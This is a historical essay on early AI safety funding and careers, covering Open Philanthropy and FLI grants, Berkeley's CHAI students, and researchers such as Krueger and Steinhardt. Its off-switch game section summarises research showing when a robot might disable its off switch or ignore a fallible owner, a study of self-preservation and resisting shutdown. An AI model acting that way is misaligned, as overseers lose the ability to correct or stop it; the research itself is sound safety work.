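Open Philanthropy concentrated its money on fewer people. In March 2017 it gave Percy Liang of Stanford $25,000 to plan a research programme, and then recommended $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and about three graduate students. The larger grant was five times what he had received from FLI. Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who worked on robotics at Berkeley, received $1,450,016 from Open Philanthropy for a four-year project with four graduate students. The Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA) received $2.4 million, also over four years. Open Philanthropy (2017) allotted $1.6 million of this to Bengio and his co-investigators, and the rest to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University.

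These three grants totaled about $5.2 million, nearly as much as FLI had divided among 37 projects. The same funder's grant to OpenAI was much larger.

| Recipient | Post at about the time | Funder | Work funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Dietterich | Professor at Oregon State; president of AAAI | FLI, 2015 | Systems that act cautiously when they meet something their designers did not foresee |
| Manuela Veloso | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon | FLI, 2015 | Robots that explain their decisions |
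| Percy Liang | Assistant professor at Stanford | FLI, 2015; Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Systems that cope with new conditions or detect their own failures |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | Technical research on risks from advanced AI |
| Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | Professors at Berkeley; Dragan was an assistant professor in 2016 | Open Philanthropy, 2017 | How badly specified objectives make robots misbehave |

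Of the recipients, Bengio seems to have changed his opinion the most. A commenter on the LessWrong post *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research* remembered him as "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" at a conference three years earlier, and credited an FLI conference in 2017 with changing his mind. Another commenter had heard that one of his students, David Krueger, was pushing for the work. These are forum anecdotes, but they fit the dates. If they are right, Bengio was still fairly unconvinced when he signed the 2015 letter, which again suggests that signing it committed people to little.

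### Two abstracts

Most of the applicants whose project descriptions FLI published wrote both a summary for the public and a technical abstract for other researchers. Comparing the two can partly show whether applicants toned down their aims.

One team proposed to use computational complexity theory to study whether AI would become "super-human", and how fast. The theory studies how the computing power needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. This growth rate affects how much AI can gain from better hardware. If each extra step of planning doubles the work, for example, a machine with twice the computing power can look only one step further ahead, so better hardware alone would not quickly make AI far more capable than people.

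The team was open about its subject. It wrote in its public summary that there was a "general consensus" that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, a much bolder claim than anything in the open letter. It was also wrong about the consensus, since Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had just written that researchers' estimates varied widely. The team weakened the claim a little in the technical abstract by adding the words "on a range of cognitive tasks".

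Liang received $255,160 for "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness" (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*), a project that looked like ordinary machine learning. It addressed an assumption built into learning algorithms, that the conditions they meet in use will resemble those in their training data. When a sensor fails or users change their preferences, this assumption breaks down, often without warning.

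Part of Liang's answer was minimax optimisation. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error on the training data, while minimax training minimises its error in whichever of a set of possible conditions it handles worst. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one driving system makes errors 2 per cent of the time in clear weather and 40 per cent in fog, and another makes errors 6 per cent of the time in clear weather and 10 per cent in fog. If 95 per cent of the training data comes from clear days, ordinary training would select the first system because its average error is lower (3.9 per cent against 6.2), but minimax training would select the second because its worst error rate is lower (10 per cent against 40).

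Liang's project doesn't require a belief in AGI, but his public summary mentioned a driving system that passes its tests without understanding "the human values underlying the desired outputs", which is close to how people describe the alignment problem. The technical abstract made a similar point without mentioning values, saying that algorithms often fail to learn "the underlying reason for making certain predictions". A researcher might make that change out of worry about colleagues' reactions or simply to be precise.

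In 2017, Open Philanthropy wrote that Liang thought the general principles behind his work were "reasonably likely to be relevant" to global catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and that it was "highly confident" he shared its interests and values. His planned topics were still familiar ones, such as attacks on machine learning systems and models that can estimate their own uncertainty. The stigma explanation predicts this kind of gap between wording and motive. But Liang also chose these topics because he could test progress on them by experiment, and he may not have held the same views in 2015.

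Levine and Dragan were more direct about AI safety, putting the term in the title of their proposal, *An Empirical Exploration of AI Safety*. They wrote in the first paragraph that optimising a fixed objective was the main source of concern for "long-term AI safety challenges". They then turned to what happens when engineers specify that objective carelessly, which they could study in robots.

All these applicants were writing to donors who cared about safety, so they had a financial reason to exaggerate their work's relevance to advanced AI and little reason to understate it. If a proposal still reads like ordinary robustness research, that is most likely what it was.

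### Whether familiar topics and secure posts made the grants harmless

The recipients do not seem to have suffered for accepting the grants, judging by their public statements and later funding. Veloso told FLI she was glad of the opportunity, and Rossi called the programme "much needed". Recipients are unlikely to complain about their colleagues in a funder's press release, so the later record is better evidence. The grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers by spring 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Liang and his students published at two leading conferences in 2016. In one paper, they showed how a system that answers questions about US geography could be guaranteed, under certain assumptions, either to answer correctly or to decline.

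We don't know how many papers reviewers rejected, but we would not expect this if the topic badly hurt a paper's chances. Funding also continued. Open Philanthropy gave MILA a further $2 million for AI safety, and in 2021 Liang, still at Stanford, received another $1.5 million over three years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*.

The simplest interpretation is that accepting safety money was harmless to professors' careers. But it may have been harmless only because the recipients already had secure careers and were doing work that their colleagues recognised. Open Philanthropy's own review gives this second interpretation some support, reporting that the organisation had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that only "nominally" dealt with safety while continuing research that the applicants would have done anyway. Researchers who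 disapproved of AI safety would have had no reason to punish people who had hardly changed their work.

The professors also had to commit little to get these grants. Many of FLI's grants paid about $60,000 a year for three years, and Open Philanthropy estimated that this annual sum was less than the cost of one graduate student. Even under the much larger grants of 2017, Liang, Levine and Dragan each planned to spend only about 20 per cent of their research time on the project, so they could have fallen back on their other research if safety had turned out to be an embarrassment.

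Open Philanthropy was openly looking for "top AI researchers", partly to establish AI safety as a field. It would have ended up with eminent professors even if untenured ones had been just as willing, so the recipients' seniority is not further evidence that only people with secure jobs dared to enter.

A better test would be someone who had an insecure post and spoke openly about advanced AI. Liang's post was insecure, because assistant professors at American universities usually do not have tenure yet, but his 2015 project could pass for ordinary machine learning. Dragan comes closer, because she had been an assistant professor only the year before and put her name to a proposal that mentioned long-term safety in its opening paragraph. But by 2017 the subject had become more respectable, and as an investigator at Russell's new centre, she had a powerful ally in her own department.

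The less flattering interpretation is probably closer to the truth for 2015, so these professors are a weak test of whether the field punished safety research. They are more useful for judging whether fear kept people out. After 2015, a researcher who privately worried about advanced AI could apply for money to study robustness or verification, publish the results at the usual conferences and point to the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI as fellow recipients. Anyone who stayed away for fear of looking foolish was overestimating the risk to their reputation, at least for that kind of work. This route was much less useful for studying questions such as whether a machine could trust a more intelligent successor, which had no respectable counterpart in everyday research.

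The grants may also have made it easier for other researchers to move into safety. Open Philanthropy thought that FLI's programme had increased the "perceived legitimacy" of safety research, though it did not know by how much. An official at the National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language similar to FLI's in a government call for proposals. Early in 2014 he had doubted that such funding would come soon.

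The 2017 grants to Stanford and Berkeley also paid for about seven graduate students. Unlike the professors, these students did not have established careers in which AI safety could be just a fifth of their work.

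## PhD students at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

Few beginners who took up AI safety before 2018 had as much support as the PhD students around Stuart Russell. His Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). The students did not have tenure, but they had funding, well-known supervisors and colleagues who shared their interest. Their careers are therefore good evidence about students with institutional support, but only indirect evidence about students who worked alone.

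### A donor, a laboratory and three supervisors

The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell thought the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year, and later roughly $7 million a year. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million, spread over ten years, from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of this already had a use or soon would. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder that might give the centre a substantial sum soon.

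The students depended heavily on one donor, but its support continued. Good Ventures is the foundation behind many of Open Philanthropy's grants. Its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records another $200,000 for research by graduate students and postdocs, and its *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of nearly $12 million over five years.

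The donor wanted, among other things, to "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It estimated a 50 per cent chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the donor's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The grant covered only about half of that spending, so it is hard to tell how much of the donor's doubt was about reputation.

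*CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) described the centre as "embedded within" the Berkeley AI Research Lab, the university's main AI laboratory, which Anca Dragan had helped to found. The centre's computer science students earned the same degrees as everyone else in their department. A student who lost interest in safety could presumably have changed topics and stayed in the same building.

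Some of them also shared supervisors. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Rohin Shah, the two students who became best known for safety research, were both advised by Russell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. This probably mattered because some deep learning researchers dismissed Russell as old-school, but they could hardly say that of Abbeel, who had pioneered deep reinforcement learning for robots and worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. Dragan studied how robots and people work together, a field that already included the question of how a machine finds out what somebody wants. A student applying for jobs could ask all three for references.

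### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and his three advisers published *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It was the first of the group's two best-known safety papers, and it identified two flaws in inverse reinforcement learning as a way of learning people's goals from their behaviour (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

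The first flaw in inverse reinforcement learning is that a robot copying a person's goals may try to get coffee for itself. Giving the robot the permanent goal of satisfying the person easily fixes this. The second flaw is that the method assumes the person is simply doing the task as well as possible, but people who want to teach slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

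The paper replaces the passive observer with a game for two players, a human and a robot:

1. Chance sets the human's preferences, represented by a number or list of numbers called θ. The human sees θ and the robot does not, though both know how likely each value was.
2. Both players see the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, and the next round begins.

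Because the robot and the human receive the same reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ and the human has a reason to teach it, so nobody has to program either behavior.

In one example from the paper, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and makes two items while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 points and one of each is worth 1, so a human who cared only about the first round would make two staples. But the robot would then conclude that the human strongly preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If the human makes one of each, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points, which more than makes up for the 0.02 points lost in the first round. The human should make one of each whenever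 θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

The example proves that an expert performance is not always the best lesson. The group also tested this in simulation, where a robot watched a simulated human move around a grid and had to learn which parts were valuable. They ran the test with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, and the robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones on every measure.

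A reviewer could check all of this without having any opinion about superintelligence. The paper mentions the long-term future of AI, citing Bostrom, in half a sentence. The rest of that sentence is about how the work is useful for designing AI systems now, and the next sentence is about self-driving cars and personal assistants. But the paper opens with Norbert Wiener's warning about machines whose operation people cannot interfere with, and returns to him at the end, so the larger concern is hard to miss.

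Its funders included DARPA, and Hadfield-Menell had a fellowship from the National Science Foundation. Neither government agency was funding safety research specifically. The DARPA programme was for simplifying complexity in scientific discovery, and the fellowship supported a promising student, whatever he chose to study.

Other students built on the game. Fisac, Gates and Hadfield-Menell, with Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths, worked on a version that uses models from cognitive science. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), the human acts as a teacher and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching. Students also worked on the game's mathematics. The original paper had shown how to convert the game into a problem with one decision-maker, but the number of actions to consider still grew exponentially with the number of possible preferences. In *An Efficient,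 Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed that exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant.

That last fact is also the model's main weakness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, credits the game with two important insights but objects that it leaves out important details. If the human really knew θ, an efficient solution might be to send it to the robot at the start, and then both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. With real people, much of the difficulty is in communicating what they want at all. The objection is serious, but researchers make similar ones about any formal model.

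### The off-switch game

The second paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), is about whether a machine would let people turn it off, which Russell had been arguing about in public. Some people had claimed that a machine would not resist unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, and the paper cites an interview with Facebook's AI expert as an example. Russell replied that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". IJCAI, the conference where he had chaired his panel in 2013, published the paper in 2017.

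In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount *U* to the human. The robot does not know *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out a cupboard. It assigns a 70 per cent chance that this would be worth 10 points to its owner, and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth minus 20 because there is something precious inside. The owner knows which is true.

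| Robot's choice | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 |

Waiting is better by 6 points, because the owner will stop the robot only in the bad case. In general, the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the value of waiting minus that of the better of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers proved that this incentive is never negative if the human chooses rationally, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

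The result is weaker if the human makes mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e* points, so the robot should wait unless the owner is wrong more than 46 per cent of the time. But a robot that was 95 per cent sure the owner would be pleased should ignore an owner who was wrong more than about 10 per cent of the time, and a robot that was completely sure would have no reason to defer to anyone who ever made mistakes. The paper reaches a similar conclusion with a more realistic model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. It also points out that deference is sometimes a bad idea. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

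The obvious remedy, making robots very uncertain, has a drawback. A robot that is too uncertain can't tell which actions are worth proposing, and the loss grows with the number of actions it could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a follow-up paper, describes the original finding as a need for "a fine balance" between too much uncertainty and too little. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers also noted a limitation of the game, in which the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about *U* from that source, and then decide for itself.

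This paper is hard to reconcile with the prediction that entrants would describe their work in safer terms than they believed. Its mathematics is familiar and closely related to a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. But the paper says openly that its two players could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all AI systems combined. Its first author was a student who did not have to look for a job until years later.

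### Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Rohin Shah

Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley in 2013 after a master's degree at MIT, and CHAI says his research there "has taken a turn" towards AI safety. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning first appeared in June 2016, two months before the centre opened, so the centre can't have attracted him to the subject. At that point his support came mainly from Russell, with help from the fellowship, and the centre supported him later.

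Hadfield-Menell finished his PhD in 2020 and accepted an assistant professorship at MIT, which he was due to start in July 2021. He is now an associate professor there, a rank that does not always carry tenure at MIT, and runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. He is the best evidence among the centre's students against the strong version of the stigma explanation, because his reputation rested on alignment and one of the world's leading computer science departments still hired him. However, the climate was better by then than when he chose his subject.

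Shah's choice looks riskier. He started his PhD in 2014 in program synthesis, which studies software that writes other software to a user's specification. He became convinced that safe, aligned AI was important and joined CHAI in his fourth year, when most students are thinking about finishing. His thesis was on systems that learn to help a person without knowing at first what the person wants. He finished in 2020, after six years. Hadfield-Menell took seven without such an abrupt change of subject, so Shah does not seem to have lost much time.

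At CHAI he wrote a regular summary of new alignment research for his colleagues. He made it public in April 2018 as the *Alignment Newsletter*, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, and it soon had hundreds of subscribers. The newsletter must have made him known to anyone hiring for safety, though it would have done little for him in program synthesis. His first job was as a research scientist at DeepMind, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *CHAI PhD Students Accept Positions at MIT, Princeton, and DeepMind*. In December 2025, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin interviewed him, he was head of AGI safety and alignment there.

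Shah did not change subject out of a belief that disaster was likely. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), recorded while he was still a student, he gave a very rough 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further work by those concerned about the long-term future. Six years later he told Wiblin that the arguments for catastrophe were suggestive but not compelling, and that this was enough to justify a lot of work.

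Both interviews are about AI risk, not his career, so they contain little about what he lost by making the change. The biographies on CHAI's website also contain little about such losses. People don't usually list rejected papers or failed job applications in a biography, and a centre that depends on donors has no reason to add them.

### The other students

CHAI's staff page includes eleven former PhD students who appear to have started before 2018. It gives no dates for Daniel Filan.

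| Student | PhD | Topic | First post listed | Latest post known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Safe interaction between robots and people | Assistant professor, Stanford | The same |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Machines that are uncertain about their objective | Assistant professor, MIT | Associate professor, MIT |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Robots that reason about their own safety | Research scientist, Waymo | Assistant professor, Princeton |
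| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Learning what a user wants | Research scientist, DeepMind | Head of AGI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | 2015–2021 | Ethics and politics of machine learning | Postdoc, Cornell Tech | Chief executive, Hortus AI |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Automatic design of training environments | Researcher, Google DeepMind | The same |
| Thanard Kurutach | 2016–2020 | Planning with learned models | Research scientist, Cruise | The same |
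| Vael Gates | 2016–2021 | Models of how people understand one another | Postdoc, Stanford | Head of community, FAR AI |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Specifying rewards; robustness | Founder, FAR AI | The same |
| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Choosing objectives for systems that affect people | Postdoc | Research scientist, Meta |
| Daniel Filan | Not given | Understanding how trained models work | Research manager, MATS | The same |

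The last column is not fully reliable for 2026. CHAI's page is undated and still lists Hadfield-Menell as about to start at MIT, so others may also have been promoted or changed jobs. MATS trains AI safety researchers, and FAR AI does AI safety research.

All eleven seem to have found good work. At least five had started their PhDs before the centre existed, so they did not come to Berkeley because of it. The later arrivals may have chosen Berkeley partly for the centre. Filan, for example, had already worked with Marcus Hutter and others in 2016 on whether an advanced AI would rewrite its own goals to make them easier to achieve.

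### Faculty jobs and the right comparison

Three of the eleven students (27 per cent) became professors, at MIT, Princeton and Stanford. Whether that is a lot depends on how often similar students become professors. The usual source would be the Taulbee Survey, which records each year where new computing PhDs from North American universities find work. But it counts only first jobs, so it would not count Fisac as a professor, because he first worked at Waymo, the driverless-car company. It also averages over many departments, most of them less prestigious than Berkeley's, so it would make the centre look better than it was. The ideal comparison would be with students who had the same supervisors but worked on something else.

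Even a perfect comparison would settle little with only eleven people. If 10 per cent of comparable students became professors, a group of eleven would include three or more professors by chance about 9 per cent of the time. If the true figure were 20 per cent, the chance would be 38 per cent. Three professors out of eleven is compatible with safety research having helped, hurt a little or made no difference. It is much harder to reconcile with the field refusing to hire such people.

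The count also depends on which students were really working on AI safety. Sadigh specialises in robotics and control, and finished her PhD less than a year and a half after the centre opened. A department could have hired her without knowing that the centre existed. Fisac worked on drones, driverless cars and collision avoidance, which engineers had regarded as respectable safety problems long before anyone worried about AGI, but he hoped that this work would also help with the "broader, long-term AI safety problem". Working in robotics could have helped him conceal that hope if he had worried about his colleagues' opinion, but CHAI published it on its website, and he may have chosen the field because he liked robots.

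Several of the others never made long-term risk their main subject. Gilbert wrote about democratic control of AI, Kurutach about planning, and Milli's more recent work includes measuring the effects of Twitter's ranking algorithm. The students who most clearly made AI safety their subject are Filan, Gleave, Hadfield-Menell and Shah. One of the four is a professor, which is almost the same proportion as in the whole group. Two of the other three work for organisations that exist to promote AI safety. Their jobs don't show whether they preferred this to a university or had fewer offers from universities than they would have had with another thesis.

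Berkeley's reputation also makes the outcomes harder to interpret. A student from its AI laboratory could expect job offers in almost any branch of AI, so a speculative thesis was less risky. The student also had more pay to give up, which CHAI's page would not show.

The page's alumni section also omits Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon and whom Russell's progress report names as a recent graduate in 2023. The students in the table took between four and seven years, so she may well have started before 2018, and including her would raise the count to four professors out of twelve. More importantly, the page does not show who gave up a PhD, or who tried a safety topic and dropped it after a bad review, and those students would be the ones to ask whether the field punished some of Berkeley's students.

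The alumni section includes several people who came to the centre after studying elsewhere. One was Alex Turner, a research fellow in 2022 and 2023, who had been a PhD student at Oregon State, which had no such centre.

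## PhD students in departments without a safety group: Krueger, Steinhardt and Turner

David Krueger at the Université de Montréal, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Alex Turner at Oregon State had no equivalent of Berkeley's safety centre, where a student worried about human extinction could talk to a supervisor who shared that worry. They had to find supervisors, funding and people who shared their concerns for themselves. Krueger and Steinhardt both became interested in AI safety before the open letter of January 2015 made it somewhat respectable. Turner changed topic in the spring of 2018, slightly too late to count as an early entrant, but he is a useful comparison because he wrote down his fears at the time.

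### David Krueger and the Montreal laboratory

Krueger went into machine learning because he was worried about it. As an undergraduate at Reed College, he took every course he could find that touched on AI and concluded that nobody in the field knew how to build a real one. He saw machine learning as glorified statistics until late 2012, when he was close to giving up on a career in music and watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on neural networks. In *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece for New Scientist, Krueger (2023) recalled that he had not expected human-level AI in his lifetime before the breakthroughs of 2012, but afterwards thought it might be a couple of decades away. He knows of only one person who entered AI earlier for fear of human extinction, Owain Evans, who later supervised him as an intern.

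In 2013 Krueger began a master's degree in Montreal. Hinton had just left academia for Google and Yann LeCun was about to leave for Facebook, so Yoshua Bengio's group was probably the best university laboratory in the world for deep learning, and Krueger was surprised to get in. He wondered whether the experts had good reasons for not worrying about extinction, or were looking forward to machines replacing people. He met a few who were looking forward to it, but most of his colleagues hadn't thought about the risk.

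Krueger kept fairly quiet at first, partly because he was still learning to program and partly because he did not know how people would react. He found out over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen after someone built superhuman AI. Krueger replied that it would "eat the earth" and that what came next was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such a machine might want to colonise the universe and would find better uses for the planet's matter, but this does not seem to have convinced them.

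The larger argument came after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had put the subject in the newspapers. Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, thought people worried because they read too much science fiction. He played down the danger on Radio Canada, then sent the laboratory's mailing list the broadcast and an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Krueger answered the whole group in an email that drew 66 replies, 21 of them his own and 11 from Bengio.

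Krueger published these memories of a decade of arguments in 2026, when many more people agreed with him, so hindsight has probably changed them somewhat. But he also reproduced the email that started the thread, which must date from early 2015 or soon after. In it he told the list that he agreed more with "the alarmists" than with their critics, though not entirely. He complained that the research priorities attached to the open letter lacked urgency, and guessed that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He wanted researchers to refocus their work radically instead of adding a little safety research to what they already did. He thought political change mattered even more, because companies and governments would be tempted to use powerful AI for its immediate benefits whatever the long-term risk.

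A student who feared that his supervisor might end his career would not have written this way. Krueger closed by saying that research on the risks of very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field", and that he was happy to discuss it with anyone. The email also confirms that at least one reader in machine learning noticed at the time how mildly the letter's agenda was worded, and suspected that this was deliberate. It is weaker evidence of how his colleagues behaved, because any mockery would have been in the replies and he has published only his own side of the correspondence.

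He writes that in those years virtually everyone he talked to about extinction "openly mocked" him, and that people called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. Their arguments didn't impress him. The one he remembers best is Bengio's point that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent.

All this seems to have been harder on Krueger socially than anything Stuart Russell or the professors with safety grants met, but there is no sign that it hurt his career. Bengio, his supervisor, wrote 11 emails in answer to him, so he presumably thought Krueger worth arguing with, and he went on publishing with him. In 2016 they and others published a paper, unrelated to AI safety, on "zoneout", a way of training neural networks that read sequences such as text one step at a time. At each step, the method randomly picks some of the network's internal values and keeps them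 as they were a step earlier, which makes the network less dependent on any one of them.

### From mockery to polite indifference

Krueger says his colleagues' manners changed around 2016, when safety researchers held their first workshops at leading machine learning conferences. By then Bengio, who had once thought the concern was nonsense, considered it valid but not pressing, and thought it was good for a few people to study it. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would reply that this was cool and that they worked on computer vision. When he asked whether they were worried, they said they hadn't really thought about it.

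He found this bizarre, and felt as though people thought he was in a cult and wanted to change the subject without being rude. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard and is outside the safety community, makes a similar comparison in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. She described academics' attitude as the suspicion you have of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Such politeness would not stop anyone from publishing a paper or finding a job, but it might well have made a student in search of a topic look elsewhere.

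By this time, according to commenters on *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, Krueger had run AI safety meetups at the laboratory, organised an online group for people who wanted to enter the field, and played a significant part in getting Bengio interested. Open Philanthropy spoke to Bengio and several of his students before making its 2017 grant. It wanted the students to be free to pursue their own ideas and to discuss them with safety researchers elsewhere. It made the grant even though some of its technical advisers had reservations about parts of Bengio's plan.

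The same funder thought the laboratory was already fairly well off and could not use much more money. This helps explain how Krueger got through his first four years there. Deep learning was booming, and the laboratory could pay him to work on it without anyone having to approve of his opinions on extinction.

### A taboo about extinction

Krueger described the climate in harsher terms to a Canadian parliamentary committee, saying that for most of his time in the field the risk of extinction was "a taboo topic" and that researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it". This is an unusually direct statement of the weak version of the stigma explanation, from someone who spent those years trying to persuade researchers. It is hard to reconcile with strangers calling his work cool.

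The two accounts are consistent if the taboo applied more to the motive than to the work. Krueger remembers the kind of AI safety that became accepted after 2016 as "sanitized", with extinction left out. He says that even in the early 2020s, researchers worried about extinction would drop hints and watch for a reaction before saying so. If he is right, a student could publish on robustness or on learning people's goals without trouble, and would feel the stigma only when explaining why. The stigma explanation predicts this pattern, and Krueger's memories support it better than the professors' grant proposals do, because he is describing what people told him in private.

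In his testimony, however, he does not name anyone who lost a post or a grant. He also had reason to present the field's silence as fear instead of disagreement, because he was asking politicians to treat the risk as an emergency. His own career suggests the fear was exaggerated, since he brought up extinction at every opportunity.

Krueger also says that around 2020, at every AI conference, he would meet half a dozen students who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors told them it was a waste of time. This comes closer to a real penalty, because a PhD student cannot easily ignore a supervisor, and it would have kept some people out whatever they believed. Krueger adds that he heard exactly the same complaint in the early days of deep learning. The professors were wrong about deep learning, though they may have been sincere both times.

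### Krueger's later posts

Krueger stayed in Montreal for his doctorate, and during his graduate studies he worked with Bengio, Roland Memisevic and Aaron Courville. He then became an assistant professor at Cambridge, according to MATS's *David Krueger*, and later returned to Montreal at the same rank. His work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, according to *David Scott Krueger*, his page at Mila, the institute that grew out of Bengio's laboratory.

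In 2025 he also became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair (CIFAR, *David Krueger*), a position that gives professors stable research money as part of Canada's national AI strategy. Mila's *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* named human extinction among the risks that his research helps to reduce. Mila had thus hired him to work on a subject that had once made his colleagues there stare at him over drinks. By January 2026, when he contributed *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) to a collection of essays, he was also chief executive of Evitable, a nonprofit he had founded to help society confront the risks of AI.

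Krueger's professorship at Cambridge was a good outcome, though the field had changed a lot by the time he got it. He has said little about how he got it. His recollections, which run to 2022, mention no rejected papers or unsuccessful job applications. He planned a final part about the public statement on extinction that he initiated in 2023, but the recent posts listed under his name in September 2026 stopped at the third part.

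### Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford

Steinhardt has written much less about how colleagues treated him, so this account relies mostly on what he did. In February 2014, as a graduate student in computer science, he sat in on GiveWell's interview with Russell, where he heard a discouraging description of the field he was about to enter.

According to GiveWell's notes, Russell gave several reasons why AI researchers neglected long-term risk. The idea of machines harming society had for years been confined to science fiction and a fringe of the AI community "usually lacking strong technical credentials". Experts who had devoted their careers to AI's benefits sometimes took warnings as attacks by people who feared technology. Time spent on distant risks would also take them away from their own projects. Even researchers willing to study the risks had no technical framework for doing so.

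Only the first two of these reasons involve stigma, and the others would have kept researchers away without it. Russell thought the main obstacle was the lack of a framework, and suggested sending about a dozen researchers on a retreat for a week or two to draw one up. He expected them to need a few more years to publish it and get some useful results.

The remark about credentials was encouraging for Steinhardt, who was earning strong ones. If the field distrusted people who worried about AI because few of them could do the mathematics, a student who could do it had less reason to fear that distrust. In June 2015 he published a blog essay on the short-term and long-term challenges of making AI systems safe. A year later, still at Stanford, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016).

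Steinhardt's supervisor was Percy Liang, one of the professors with safety grants. Liang wrote papers with him on the questions those grants were meant to cover, and they organised workshops together. Steinhardt also had fellowships from the Hertz Foundation and the National Science Foundation, neither of which was connected with AI safety. A student with his own funding costs a professor less to supervise, so the professor has less reason to object to his choice of topic. While still a student, Steinhardt also advised Open Philanthropy, one of the main donors to AI safety, on technical questions about AI.

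Steinhardt combined safety with ordinary machine learning, as in a 2016 paper with Liang on estimating how often a system makes mistakes when nobody has marked its answers. This can be done if the system has several independent sources of evidence.

A simplified version, with invented numbers, uses three programs that each decide whether a photograph shows a cat. Nobody knows the right answers, but anyone can count how often two programs agree. Assume the programs make mistakes independently and each is better than a coin toss. Define a program's skill as twice its accuracy minus one, so that a perfect program scores 1 and a guessing program scores 0. For any two programs, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals the product of their skills.

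| Pair of programs | Rate of agreement | Product of their skills |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the two products that involve A, and dividing by the one that does not, gives the square of A's skill: 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. A's skill is therefore 0.8, which means it is right 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C. If the programs were later used in a new city and started to disagree more often, their owner could work out which of them had got worse without labelling any photographs.

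The method fails if the programs tend to make the same mistakes, as programs trained on the same photographs often do. The problem interests engineers who want to know whether a driverless car still recognises pedestrians in fog. It also interests people who worry about AGI and want to know how humans could supervise a machine whose answers they cannot check. Steinhardt did not have to tell reviewers which of these uses he had in mind.

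### The 2016 workshops

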